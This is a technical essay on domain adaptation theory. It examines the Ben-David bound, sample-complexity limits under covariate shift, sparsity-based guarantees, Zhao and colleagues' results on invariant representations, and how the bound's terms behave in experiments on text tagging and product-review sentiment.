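The second row is a slightly unfair test, because it involves conditional shift, whereas reweighting is meant for covariate shift. We can remove this objection by replacing the source inputs between 0.9 and 1 with closely spaced "odd" points labelled 1, and the target inputs with the "even" points between them. Covariate shift now holds whichever label the even points have. A method that chooses weights to match the domains on intervals, as Mansour and colleagues proposed, still moves the weight to the odd points and fails if the even points are labelled 0. Ben-David and his co-authors also use this modified example to prove that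 covariate shift and a small λ are not sufficient.

### How much data covariate shift requires

All these failures under covariate shift use target inputs that never occur in the source. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that even when the source covers the whole target, adaptation under covariate shift can require an impractically large number of examples. *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the full argument.

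Suppose the source is uniform over all N possible inputs. Half of them are labelled 1 and half are labelled 0, with no pattern. The target is uniform over one of these halves, so all target inputs have the same label. H contains only two rules, "always 1" and "always 0", and one of them makes no errors on the target. A single labelled target example would be enough to tell which one.

The two domains are closely related by most measures. They share a labelling rule, and every target input is half as likely in the source as in the target. The discrepancy term is zero because the two rules in the hypothesis class disagree on every input. Only λ reflects the difficulty. It equals 1/2 because each of these two rules is wrong on half of the source.

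An unlabelled target example helps only if the same input also appears in the labelled source sample. With s source examples and t target examples, the average number of matching pairs is st/N, so the learner needs st to be roughly N. The theorem makes this precise. If a learner must reach a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and ε + δ is at most 1/4, then no algorithm succeeds in every such case when

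s + t < √(N ln 2) − 1

For inputs with 20 yes-or-no features, N is about a million and the limit is about 850 examples. For inputs with 100 such features, the limit is about 940 trillion examples.

Most of these examples can be unlabelled. In the 20-feature case, ten labelled source examples and about 105,000 unlabelled target examples give one match on average. Ben-David and Urner proved more generally that, in some settings, the labelled source sample needs to grow only with the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning, if the unlabelled target sample is very large. Their algorithm uses the target sample to decide which source examples to keep.

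The result also limits reweighting under covariate shift. A learner given the ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) for every input could solve this problem easily, since the ratio is 2 in the target half and 0 elsewhere. Estimating the ratios well enough must therefore take just as much data. This difficulty did not arise in the single-feature spam example because there were only two possible inputs.

Assuming that similar inputs have similar labels helps mainly when there are few features. Urner analysed the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each target input the label of the closest source example. Her bound on its target error includes a term for regions without source examples. If one divides the input space into boxes with sides of 0.1, and each box is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, reducing this term to 1% takes about 7,400 source examples in two dimensions and about 740 billion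 in ten.

### The claim that realistic tasks are simple

Ben-David and his co-authors expected such cases not to arise in realistic problems, because a rich enough hypothesis class would fit both domains and the labelling functions would differ little. They also reasoned, in a passage of the 2010 paper quoted by Redko and colleagues, that when λ is large there is no hope of finding a good target hypothesis by training on the source alone. That is a reason to include λ in the bound, but it is not evidence that λ is small.

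Whether λ is small for the tasks and classes people use is an empirical question. If it is, that rules out the example of the odd and even points, whose labels alternate from one number to the next, and the patternless source labels in Ben-David and Urner's construction. It does not help with the reweighting example, where λ is already small and the discrepancy is the problem. A richer class also has a drawback, since it can raise the discrepancy term.

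The claim is more plausible for some tasks than for others. Urner argues that covariate shift is a reasonable assumption for part-of-speech tagging because an adjective is an adjective in any kind of text. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of doctors, who would probably reach the same diagnosis from X-rays of one patient taken on similar but different machines. Both examples support a shared labelling rule, but a small λ also requires some hypothesis in H to come close to that rule in both domains. In lecture slides from 2012, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David called covariate shift reasonable for tagging but liable to fail elsewhere, and he listed which assumptions make sense in practice as an open question.

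Checking that λ is small for a new task requires target labels, and a developer who has them can often estimate the target error directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 randomly chosen labelled target examples are enough to estimate the error of one fixed classifier to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Estimating λ is harder because it also requires a search for the best joint hypothesis. Labels from earlier tasks can make a small λ more credible, but the next task could still be an exception.

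Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case theorems give too much weight to hard but rare cases. They assume a known probability distribution over possible tasks and ask how well a learner can do on average. They measure difficulty by the uncertainty about target labels that remains after the learner has used all its data, and prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's error. If the two opposite target labellings are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit per label and the best possible average error is 50%. If one is nine times as likely as the other, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the best average error is 10%. The belief that realistic tasks are simple can therefore be expressed as probabilities over tasks, but those probabilities still have to come from outside the data.

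### What sparsity buys

A stronger assumption about the labelling rule can make up for large differences between the domains. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. In the target photos that pixel is yellow, a change nobody expects to matter. But suppose H contains both the correct rule and a rule that reverses the correct answer whenever the pixel is yellow. The two rules agree on every source photo and disagree on every target photo, so the discrepancy term is 1 and the Ben-David bound is vacuous.

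Their theorem concerns sparse hypotheses, which use at most k of the n available features. It assumes that the true labelling rule f is sparse too and is the same in both domains. For a learned hypothesis h, let A be the set of features that h or f uses, at most 2k in total. The overlap condition is that, for some r between 0 and 1,

Pr_S[E] ≥ r · Pr_T[E]

for every event E that depends only on the features in A and has a target probability of at least ε. If the two domains have the same distribution over these features, r = 1. The other features may change in any way.

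The guarantee requires a number of labelled source examples m that satisfies

m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/(rε) · log(1/(δrε))

where d is the VC dimension of the rules on k features and C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every sparse hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the source sample then has a target error of at most ε in every target domain that meets the overlap condition for that hypothesis.

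To prove this, suppose h is wrong on at least a share ε of the target. Whether h is wrong on an input depends only on the features in A, so by the overlap condition h is wrong on at least a share rε of the source. With m training examples, it is very likely that every sparse hypothesis with source error of at least rε makes at least one training mistake, so a sparse hypothesis that makes none very probably has target error below ε.

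Aaronson and colleagues consider a small discrepancy too strong a requirement, one that cases of practical interest almost never meet. Their own condition is weaker in that it ignores changes in features that neither h nor f uses. The penalty for searching through many features is also small, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n. But their condition is stricter about the features that do matter, where a small discrepancy is not enough. In the example of the odd and even points, the discrepancy term is 1/n, which can be arbitrarily small, but the target points have probability zero in the source, so no positive r satisfies the overlap condition and the theorem correctly gives no guarantee. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also proposes a bound based on the extent to which the source covers the target, on the grounds that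 penalising the distance between densities is often wasteful.

A developer cannot fully check the overlap condition without knowing which features f uses. In the earlier two-feature spam example, one filter flags messages from strangers. Checking only the feature that this filter uses would show no change. The check reveals that the condition fails only if it also covers the feature that determines spam, which is whether the message asks for money. Checking every set of 2k features would catch this, but it would also warn about changes that do not matter.

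The theorem also has no λ term only because it assumes that some sparse rule is always right in both domains, which makes λ zero. For arbitrary labels, Aaronson and colleagues prove a version for the sparse hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes. That hypothesis has target error at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest source error of any sparse hypothesis. The overlap condition now involves the features of the ideal joint hypothesis instead of those of f. Both λ and these features depend on the target labels.

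## What Zhao et al. proved about indistinguishable representations

A developer who can't estimate λ can still train a neural network to reduce the other two terms of the Ben-David bound. But even if the source error ends up low and no domain classifier can tell the source features from the target features, the target error may still be high.

Many adaptation methods for neural networks relied on this inference. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that the inference is invalid even when the alignment is perfect and the source error is zero. They also proved that if the class proportions differ between the domains, any classifier that uses aligned features must make mistakes in at least one domain.

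A representation that maps every input to the same constant is perfectly aligned but useless, so alignment alone does not guarantee transfer. In most tasks, a developer would notice this failure because no classifier could achieve a low source error. The harder question is whether an aligned representation with a low source error can still fail on the target task.

### Two intervals mapped onto one

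In the counterexample, source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0] and have the label 1 if they are above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform on [1, 2] and have the label 1 if they are below 3/2. The rule that gives the label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is always right in both domains, so λ is 0 if H contains all such interval rules.

Now let the representation be

g(x) = x + 1 if x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 if x > 0

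This shifts the source interval to the right and the target interval to the left, so that both sets of features are uniform on [0, 1]. No domain classifier can do better than guessing. The labels, however, end up in opposite positions:

| Feature z = g(x) | Source label | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Any label a classifier gives to a value of z is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Since z has the same distribution in both, the source and target errors of every classifier add up to 1. For example, a cut-off at 1/2 gives a source error of 0 and a target error of 1, and a classifier that always answers 1 has an error of 1/2 in each domain.

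The Ben-David bound still holds. On the features, λ has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound for the cut-off at 1/2 is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which equals the target error but is vacuous. Before the map, the discrepancy term was 1 because the two input intervals do not overlap, so the bound for a rule with no source error was also 1 (0 + 1 + 0). The map moved the 1 from the discrepancy term, which the developer can estimate, to λ, which the developer cannot estimate. A developer who tracked only the first two terms would have seen their sum fall from 1 to 0.

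The map also increased the target error. An interval rule that fits the source perfectly starts at −1/2 and ends at 0 or above, so its target error is at most 1/2. A classifier that fits the source perfectly using z is wrong on every target input.

The alignment would have worked if the representation had sent each target input x to 2 − x instead, which reverses the order of the target interval. The features would again be uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, but the cut-off at 1/2 would always be right in both. The source error and the domain classifier's error are the same for the two representations, so a training objective that combines only these quantities has the same value for both and doesn't favor the one that works.

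### A lower bound from class proportions

In the interval example, half of the inputs in each domain have the label 1. The main theorem of Zhao and colleagues concerns domains with different class proportions. A classifier given identically distributed features must predict the label 1 equally often in both domains, so if the true rates are 50% and 90%, its predictions cannot match both rates.

The theorem measures differences between distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with the average M = ½(P + Q), it is

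D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under P of log₂(P/M). D_JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Its square root, d_JS, is a true distance, so going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

Let Z be the features, Y the true label and Ŷ the label that a classifier h predicts from Z, with subscripts for the domain. Here ε_S and ε_T are the errors of the whole classifier, from input to prediction. The proof has four steps:

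1. d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T). The predictions differ between the domains by no more than the features do.
2. d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d_JS(Ŷ_T, Y_T), by the triangle inequality.
3. d_JS(Y_S, Ŷ_S) ≤ √ε_S, and likewise for the target. The divergence between two distributions of a yes-or-no label is at most the difference between their rates of label 1, and the true and predicted rates can differ only through mistakes.
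4. d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) ≤ √ε_S + √ε_T ≤ √(2(ε_S + ε_T)), by combining the first three steps and then using a standard inequality for square roots.

Step 1 is a case of the data-processing inequality. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose a domain and then draws an example from it. D_JS(Z_S, Z_T) is how many bits of information the features give about the coin toss. The classifier computes its prediction from the features alone, so the prediction cannot give more information about the toss than the features do.

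Squaring both sides of step 4 gives the theorem, which applies when the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

For positive rates of 50% and 90%, D_JS(Y_S, Y_T) is about 0.147. If the features are perfectly aligned, d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) is 0 and the source and target errors must add up to at least 0.147/2, or about 0.07. If the source error is also 0, the first inequality in step 4 gives a stronger lower bound of 0.147 on the target error.

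The theorem does not depend on how the network was trained or on the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues show that it also holds when separate networks compute the source and target features, as in some adaptation methods. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to any number of classes and to methods whose domain classifier receives the network's predictions as well as its features.

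### A simpler version that is usually stronger

Working directly with the rates of label 1 gives a shorter proof and, in most cases, a higher limit. Let p_S and p_T be the true rates and p̂_S and p̂_T the predicted ones. Then

|p_S − p_T| ≤ |p_S − p̂_S| + |p̂_S − p̂_T| + |p̂_T − p_T|

The first and last terms on the right are at most ε_S and ε_T. The middle term is at most TV(Z_S, Z_T), the largest difference in probability that the two domains give to any set of features. This is half of the distance d₁ used earlier, so it runs from 0 to 1. Rearranging gives

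ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_S − p_T| − TV(Z_S, Z_T)

For rates of 50% and 90% and perfect alignment, the errors must add up to at least 0.4, more than five times the Jensen-Shannon bound. The Jensen-Shannon bound can be stronger when the alignment is only partial, but the advantage may be tiny. If the features take just two values, one of which has probability 30% in the source and 70% in the target, the simpler bound is 0 and the Jensen-Shannon bound is less than 0.001.

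Zhao and Gordon (2019) published this version in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, where the two distributions describe two groups of people instead of two domains. There, aligned features ensure demographic parity, meaning a classifier gives the favourable label to both groups at the same rate. If the groups' true rates differ, a classifier that satisfies parity must make some errors, and the inequality gives a lower bound on its error. They note that this bound can't be raised in general, because a constant prediction attains it when one group has only positive labels and the other only negative ones.

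The minimum of 0.4 can also be reached in the example with rates of 50% and 90%. Suppose the features take two values, a and b, and the representation sends source positives to a and source negatives to b. It sends five-ninths of the target positives to a, and the other target positives and all target negatives to b. Each value then has a probability of one half in both domains. A classifier that answers 1 for a and 0 for b makes no mistakes on the source and is wrong on 40% of the target.

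The inequality also limits how well aligned the features of a good classifier can be. If a classifier is always right in both domains, the total variation between its source and target features must be at least 0.4, so some domain classifier must have a balanced error of 30% or less. One such domain classifier guesses "target" whenever the original classifier predicts the label 1. It is right for 90% of target examples and 50% of source examples, an average of 70%. Therefore, when class proportions differ, a domain classifier that does better than chance doesn't show that the representation is bad.

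Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, study the whole range of possible compromises by plotting each representation as a point, with its information about the label on one axis and its information about the domain on the other. A constant representation is at the origin. The ideal point, with all the label information and no domain information, is generally unattainable if the label and the domain are statistically dependent. In the running example, with both domains equally common, a representation that fully determines the label must give at least 0.147 bits of information about the domain.

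Zhao and Gordon tested their inequality on a network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. In this data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn that much, a difference of 0.197. They trained the network against a second network trained to identify the person's gender from the features, and varied the weight of the penalty for features that reveal gender. The minimum in the last column of the table is 0.197 minus the difference between the predicted rates for men and women.

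| Weight of the penalty | Sum of the two groups' errors | Difference in predicted rates | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The results are consistent with the inequality, but it explains little of the pattern. When the penalty weight increased from 0 to 5, the minimum rose by 0.157 but the actual sum rose by only 0.020. The network was already making far more mistakes than the minimum, so it could equalise its predictions largely by changing which mistakes it made. When the weight increased from 5 to 50, the sum rose by 0.065 although the minimum hardly changed. The inequality does not explain that increase, which may have occurred because the stronger penalty removed information about income.

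### What the lower bound leaves open

The lower bound gives no information when class proportions match. In the interval example, both domains have a positive rate of 50%, so both versions of the bound give a minimum of 0, while the actual sum is 1. Zhao and colleagues point this out. Equal class proportions allow an aligned representation to match each class with its counterpart, but do not ensure it. Unequal proportions force some mismatching. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of two hospitals, one with mostly pneumonia and the other with mostly enlarged hearts, where alignment may match the features of one disease with those of the other.

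The theorem also bounds the sum of the source and target errors, not the target error alone. With rates of 50% and 90%, a classifier on aligned features can be always right on the target if it is wrong on 40% of the source. A developer who selects for low source error would reject that classifier, and a classifier with no source error must have a target error of at least 40%.

Zhao and colleagues go further, writing that if class proportions differ significantly, minimising the source error and the distance between the features "will only increase the target error". The sentence also appears in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*. On a poster for the paper, they state that alignment "provably hurts" when the label distributions differ.

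The theorem does not establish this, because it does not compare the target error before and after alignment. Suppose the source mail is in English and half of it is spam, while the new user's mail is in German and 90% of it is spam. A filter that has learned only English words flags none of the German messages, so its target error is 90%. A filter that uses the representation with values a and b described above has no source error and a target error of 40%, so alignment more than halves the target error even though the class proportions differ.

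The theorem shows that perfect alignment combined with zero source error limits how well a classifier can do on the target. This combination is certain to hurt if the unadapted classifier's target error is already below the difference in class proportions. Otherwise it may help or hurt, and experiments such as the paper's digit-recognition tests are needed to find out which.

### The upper bound without λ

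Zhao and colleagues also wanted an upper bound without λ, because λ is usually intractable to compute and can make the bound loose by including errors from both domains. For hypotheses that answer 0 or 1, their Theorem 4.1 is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|}

The last term is the average difference between the labelling functions, as in the total-variation bound of Ben-David and colleagues. The theorem in effect replaces the total variation in that bound with the smaller discrepancy term, which a developer can estimate.

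They state the theorem for any function class, but the proof in their appendix requires more. Its first line is

ε_T(h) = ε_T(h, f_T) ≤ ε_S(h, f_T) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

This step applies the discrepancy term to the pair h and f_T, where f_T is the target labelling function. The discrepancy term and the lemma cited in the proof both cover only pairs of hypotheses in H, so the step is justified only if f_T belongs to H. The version of the bound with the average over the target uses the pair h and f_S, so it needs f_S to belong to H.

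Without this condition the theorem is false. In the earlier two-feature spam example, let H contain only the filter that flags messages from strangers and its reverse. These two filters disagree on every message, so the discrepancy term is 0. The labelling rule, which depends on whether a message asks for money, is the same in both domains, so the last term is also 0. The first filter has no source error, so the theorem would give it a target error of 0, but its actual target error is 1. The Ben-David bound still holds because λ is 1 for this class.

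The odd and even points are another counterexample. With one labelling rule for both domains, the theorem would limit the target error to 1/6, but the error can be 1.

One way to repair the theorem is to return to total variation, which covers every set of inputs, including those on which h and a labelling function disagree. Zhao and Gordon prove a bound of this kind on the difference between two groups' errors. Their bound includes an extra allowance for random labels and places no condition on H.

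The other repair is to assume that both labelling functions belong to H, but then the Ben-David bound is at least as tight as the bound without λ. The hypothesis f_S has zero source error, so λ is at most its target error, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|. By the same argument with f_T, λ is at most E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|. λ is therefore never larger than the term that replaces it.

This conflicts with an example in which Zhao and colleagues describe their bound as tighter. The example uses the two intervals before any map and a class of hypotheses that give the label 0 inside some interval and 1 outside. For this class λ is 1/2, not 1 as they state. The hypothesis that gives 0 from −1 to −1/2 and 1 elsewhere makes no mistakes on the source, and on the target it is wrong only above 3/2, which is half of the inputs. No hypothesis in the class has a lower combined error. If the interval misses all the inputs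 labelled 0 in one domain, the error in that domain is at least 1/2. If it reaches inputs labelled 0 in both domains, it also covers every input labelled 1, so the two errors add up to at least 1.

Their last term is also 1/2, so the two bounds are equal in this example. If the class instead contains rules that assign 1 inside an interval, λ is 0 while their last term stays at 1/2, so the Ben-David bound is tighter. The difference matters little in practice here, since the discrepancy term is 1 for both classes and all these bounds are vacuous. The published version contains the same theorem and value for λ.

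These errors do not affect the counterexample or the lower bound, whose proofs do not use Theorem 4.1. But they affect one piece of advice Zhao and colleagues draw from the theorem, that under covariate shift it is enough to match the input distributions and achieve a small source error. This is enough only if the labelling function belongs to H. For a learned representation, covariate shift must also hold for the features, and it does not in the interval example.

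### What a representation discards

In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, written at about the same time, Fredrik Johansson, David Sontag and Rajesh Ranganath trace the problem to information that the representation discards. They start with the class H of all classifiers that a network could produce by combining a representation with a classifier on its features. Fixing the representation leaves a smaller class, which can have a lower discrepancy term but a higher λ. Training to reduce the first two terms of the bound may therefore increase λ, the third.

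Their illustration resembles the two-feature spam example. One feature determines the label, and the other predicts it perfectly in the source but is always misleading in the target. A representation that keeps either feature alone is perfectly aligned and allows a classifier with no source error, so the learner cannot tell which representation supports a classifier that is also right on the target.

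To describe the loss, Johansson and colleagues derive a different upper bound, assuming covariate shift in the inputs. For classification errors it has three terms:

- **Weighted source error:** source mistakes count in proportion to the ratio p_T(z)/p_S(z) wherever the source density reaches a chosen threshold, and with a weight of 1 elsewhere.
- **Lack of support:** this adds up the amount by which the target density exceeds the source density, over features where the source density is below the threshold.
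- **Excess information loss η:** this is the classifier's target error minus the error it would have on the same features if their labels followed the source probabilities.

The developer can estimate the first two terms but not η, which depends on target labels. In the interval example after the map, the first two terms are 0 for the cut-off at 1/2, and η is 1. The developer therefore can't detect the problem using the new bound, for the same reason they couldn't using the Ben-David bound.

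If the representation is invertible, meaning that the features determine the original input, η is 0. But an invertible representation only renames the inputs, so it cannot make separate domains overlap. The two original intervals share no inputs, so the lack-of-support term is 1 for any invertible map. Only a map that merges source inputs with target inputs can create overlap, and the developer cannot check whether the merged inputs have matching labels. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that η tends to be larger for representations that are further from invertible. They suggest training the network so that the original input can be reconstructed from its features, as some existing methods do.

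A representation can discard information that a classifier needs and still determine the label within each domain. In the interval example, z determines the label in both the source and the target, but by different rules. The map removes the information about which domain an input came from, and a single classifier needs this to choose between the rules.

Johansson and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. Their source was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and their target was the same collection with some of the ten digits removed. A classifier trained only on the source should do well, since the source contains every kind of target image. But aligning the source and target features conflicts with the difference in their class proportions. With several classes, the total variation between the class proportions replaces |p_S − p_T| in the lower bound. If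 the ten digits are equally common in the source and three are missing from the target, the total variation is 0.3, so a network with perfectly aligned features and no source error must be wrong on at least 30% of the target images.

The target error of networks trained to align the domains rose steadily as the researchers removed more digits. They then kept each network's features fixed and trained a new classifier on them using target labels. Its error was almost as low as that of a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The features still contained the information needed to recognise the target digits, but the classifier trained on source labels did not use it correctly. When the target images also had photographs in the background, alignment helped as long as the class proportions were similar. As the proportions diverged, it eventually did no better than training on the source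 alone.

### Aligning each class separately

If mismatched classes are the problem, a natural remedy is to require the features to match within each class instead of overall. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition generalised label shift. A representation satisfies it if, for every class y,

Pr_S(Z | Y = y) = Pr_T(Z | Y = y)

Ordinary label shift imposes the same requirement on the raw inputs, which is unrealistic for domains such as computer-generated images and real photographs. Generalised label shift imposes it only on the features, and allows class proportions to differ between domains without ruling out a perfect classifier. Features that encode only the correct label satisfy the condition for any class proportions, although their overall distributions differ between domains when the proportions do.

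Under generalised label shift, a classifier on the features has the same error rate within each class in both domains. Its overall error in either domain is an average of these rates, weighted by the class proportions, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. It follows that

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 max_y Pr_S(Ŷ ≠ Y | Y = y)

Computing the right-hand side requires only source labels. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 4% of positives and 10% of negatives in both domains. If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, its error is 7% on the source and 4.6% on the target. The sum is 11.6%, below the limit of 20%. If the condition holds only approximately, a second theorem adds a term for the largest difference between the domains in how often the classifier mistakes one particular class for another.

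Verifying the condition directly would take target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore derive a consequence that involves only unlabelled target data. Give each source example of class y the weight

w_y = Pr_T(Y = y) / Pr_S(Y = y)

Under generalised label shift, the weighted source features must have the same distribution as the target features. In the example, the weights are 1.8 for positives and 0.2 for negatives. The developer can estimate them from the share of target examples that the classifier labels 1, just as the share of messages with links gave the new spam share under label shift. The developer can then train networks on the weighted objective instead of the ordinary one.

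However, this calculation assumes generalised label shift, and matching the weighted distributions does not prove that the condition holds. In the interval example, the cut-off at 1/2 makes no source mistakes and labels half of the target as 1, so the estimated positive rate is correct at 50%. Both weights are 1, and the features match exactly. But source positives all have features above 1/2 and target positives all have features below 1/2, so the two groups do not overlap and the condition fails.

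Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that passing the test is sufficient under an additional assumption: the feature space divides into one region per class, and in both domains every example falls in the region for its own class. This assumption excludes the interval example, but it also implies that a single classifier on the features is always right in both domains, so λ is zero. They also prove, without the assumption, an upper bound on how far the features of a class can differ between the domains, but this bound includes the target error itself.

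## What the terms come to when they are measured

Ben-David and his co-authors measured parts of their bound in two experiments on text, in 2006 and 2010. Both used linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks. The measured terms helped explain why some sources and representations worked better than others, but their sum was not a usable limit on the target error.

### From financial news to biomedical abstracts

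The 2006 experiment used the part-of-speech tagging task mentioned earlier, with the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. Ben-David and colleagues describe a labelled source sample of 100 sentences, or about 2,500 words, and 500,000 unlabelled words from each domain. They compared three representations:

- **Original features:** about 3 million yes-or-no features of a word and its context.
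- **Random projection:** 200 features, each a randomly weighted sum of the original ones.
- **Structural correspondence learning:** 200 features that reflect how often the original features occur together with "pivot" features, which are common in both kinds of text.

For each representation, they trained a tagger on the source and a linear domain classifier on the unlabelled words. The fourth column below gives the domain classifier's error, calculated from the estimated divergence d̂_H using the identity d̂_H = 2(1 − 2·err).

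| Representation | Training loss | Estimated divergence | Domain classifier's error | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 5% | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 44% | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 45% | 21.6% |

The random projection and structural correspondence learning both use 200 features and have almost the same divergence, but the random projection leads to more than twice as many tagging errors. It makes the domains hard to tell apart by discarding information, including information needed for tagging, so its training loss is high. Structural correspondence learning has low loss and low divergence, and it has the lowest target error.

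According to the paper's text, the random projection has a much lower error rate than the original features, but the table lists 56.1% for the random projection and 25.3% for the original features. The table is probably right, because Ben-David and colleagues predict elsewhere in the paper that random projections will perform poorly.

Adding the training loss to half the divergence, as in the corrected bound, gives 0.90 for the original features, 0.37 for the random projection and 0.18 for structural correspondence learning. The sum is lowest for the best representation but ranks the other two in the wrong order. For both 200-feature representations it is also lower than the tagging error. This is consistent with the theorem because the sum omits λ and the allowances for sampling error. The columns are also not fully comparable, because the loss is a smooth substitute for an error rate and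 the tagging error covers the full set of tags, whereas the theorem concerns two classes.

### Sentiment in product reviews

In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues used Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The task was to tell from the text whether the reviewer liked the product. One or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. Each category had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones. The classifiers were linear rules on the counts of 1,600 frequent words and word pairs, so their VC dimension was 1,601.

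Clothing was the target and the other categories were possible sources. A linear domain classifier gave an estimate ζ of the divergence between each source and the target. Classifiers trained on sources with a higher ζ had a higher target error. Ben-David and colleagues report that ζ and target error correlate well, but one target and at most four sources provide limited evidence.

They assumed that λ was negligible, reasoning that a single classifier could probably serve every category by giving positive weight to all positive words and negative weight to all negative ones. They gave no estimate of λ, although their data included target labels.

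The main purpose of the experiment was to test the weighting of source against target data. Ben-David and colleagues varied α, the weight on the target training error, and compared the actual target error with a simplified version of their bound:

√((d/m) · (α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β))) + (1 − α)ζ

Here m is the number of labelled examples and β is the share of them that come from the target. The first term is large when most of the weight falls on a small sample. The second penalises relying on a distant source. The simplified bound and the measured error had similar shapes as α varied, and the α that minimised the bound also gave a low error. The best α was higher with more target labels. The bound's values were not realistic, since for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.

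The theory also gives a formula for the best α. Let m_S and m_T be the numbers of labelled source and target examples, and let D² = d/A² be the threshold given earlier, beyond which the learner should ignore the source. If m_T is below D², then

α = m_T/(m_S + m_T) · (1 + m_S/√(D²(m_S + m_T) − m_S·m_T))

The earlier values of d = 1,601 and A = 0.715 give a D² of about 3,130. With 10,000 source reviews and 500 target reviews, the best α is 0.14, so each target review counts about three times as much as a source review. If the number of target reviews rises to 2,500, the best α is 0.73, and each target review counts about eleven times as much as a source review.

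Ben-David and colleagues' formula does not contain the second threshold they describe, below which a source sample is too small to be worth using. For any m_T below D², α is less than 1, although it approaches 1 as the source sample shrinks.

The figure of 3,130 also depends on simplifying the term for labelled data by dropping its constants and logarithms. With these restored and A still at 0.715, the threshold exceeds 300,000. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern, in which source data becomes less useful as target labels accumulate, better than it supports any particular number.

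### The allowance for a finite sample

The simplified bound also leaves out the sampling allowance for the divergence because it assumes a large unlabelled sample, though the sample is small by the theorem's standard. With d = 1,601, 5,500 unlabelled reviews per category and 95% confidence, the square-root term given earlier is about 9.3, which alone makes the bound vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 98 million unlabelled reviews from each category, roughly 18,000 times as many. The separate allowance for the training error on 1,600 labelled reviews adds 2.6. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for the full bound to give meaningful numbers.

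Representations with fewer features need less data. In the tagging experiment, the allowance for a linear classifier is about 0.42 with 200 features and over 50 with the original 3 million, if one treats the 500,000 words from each domain as independent examples. The 0.42 is slightly optimistic for structural correspondence learning, because the theorem assumes a representation fixed in advance and this method computes its representation from unlabelled text.

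The numbers are far worse for neural networks. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) cites a result that the VC dimension of common network types grows at least in proportion to p·l·log(p/l), where p is the number of parameters and l the number of layers. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million parameters. Even if its VC dimension were only 25 million, an allowance of 0.1 would require about 2.3 trillion unlabelled examples from each domain.

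The allowance of 9.3 is large because it must hold for every pair of hypotheses at once, so an estimate from 5,500 examples need not be wrong by that much. A single trained domain classifier is much easier to assess. If a developer tests it on 5,500 fresh examples from each domain, Hoeffding's inequality gives the difference between the two domains in the probability of the set it picks out to within 0.04, with 95% confidence. But the divergence is the largest difference over all the sets, and another classifier may pick out a set with a larger difference.

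### An estimate that can only be too low

Apart from a small sampling error, a domain classifier tested on fresh data gives a lower limit on the distance between two domains, but the bound needs an upper limit. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this about their 2010 estimate. Breitholtz and Johansson raise the same objection for neural networks, where the hypothesis class is too rich to search for the largest difference.

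If a domain classifier does no better than guessing, the domains may be alike, or the classifier may just be weak. High accuracy is more informative. If a rule in HΔH correctly identifies the domain of about 90% of fresh examples, the discrepancy term is at least about 0.8, up to sampling error.

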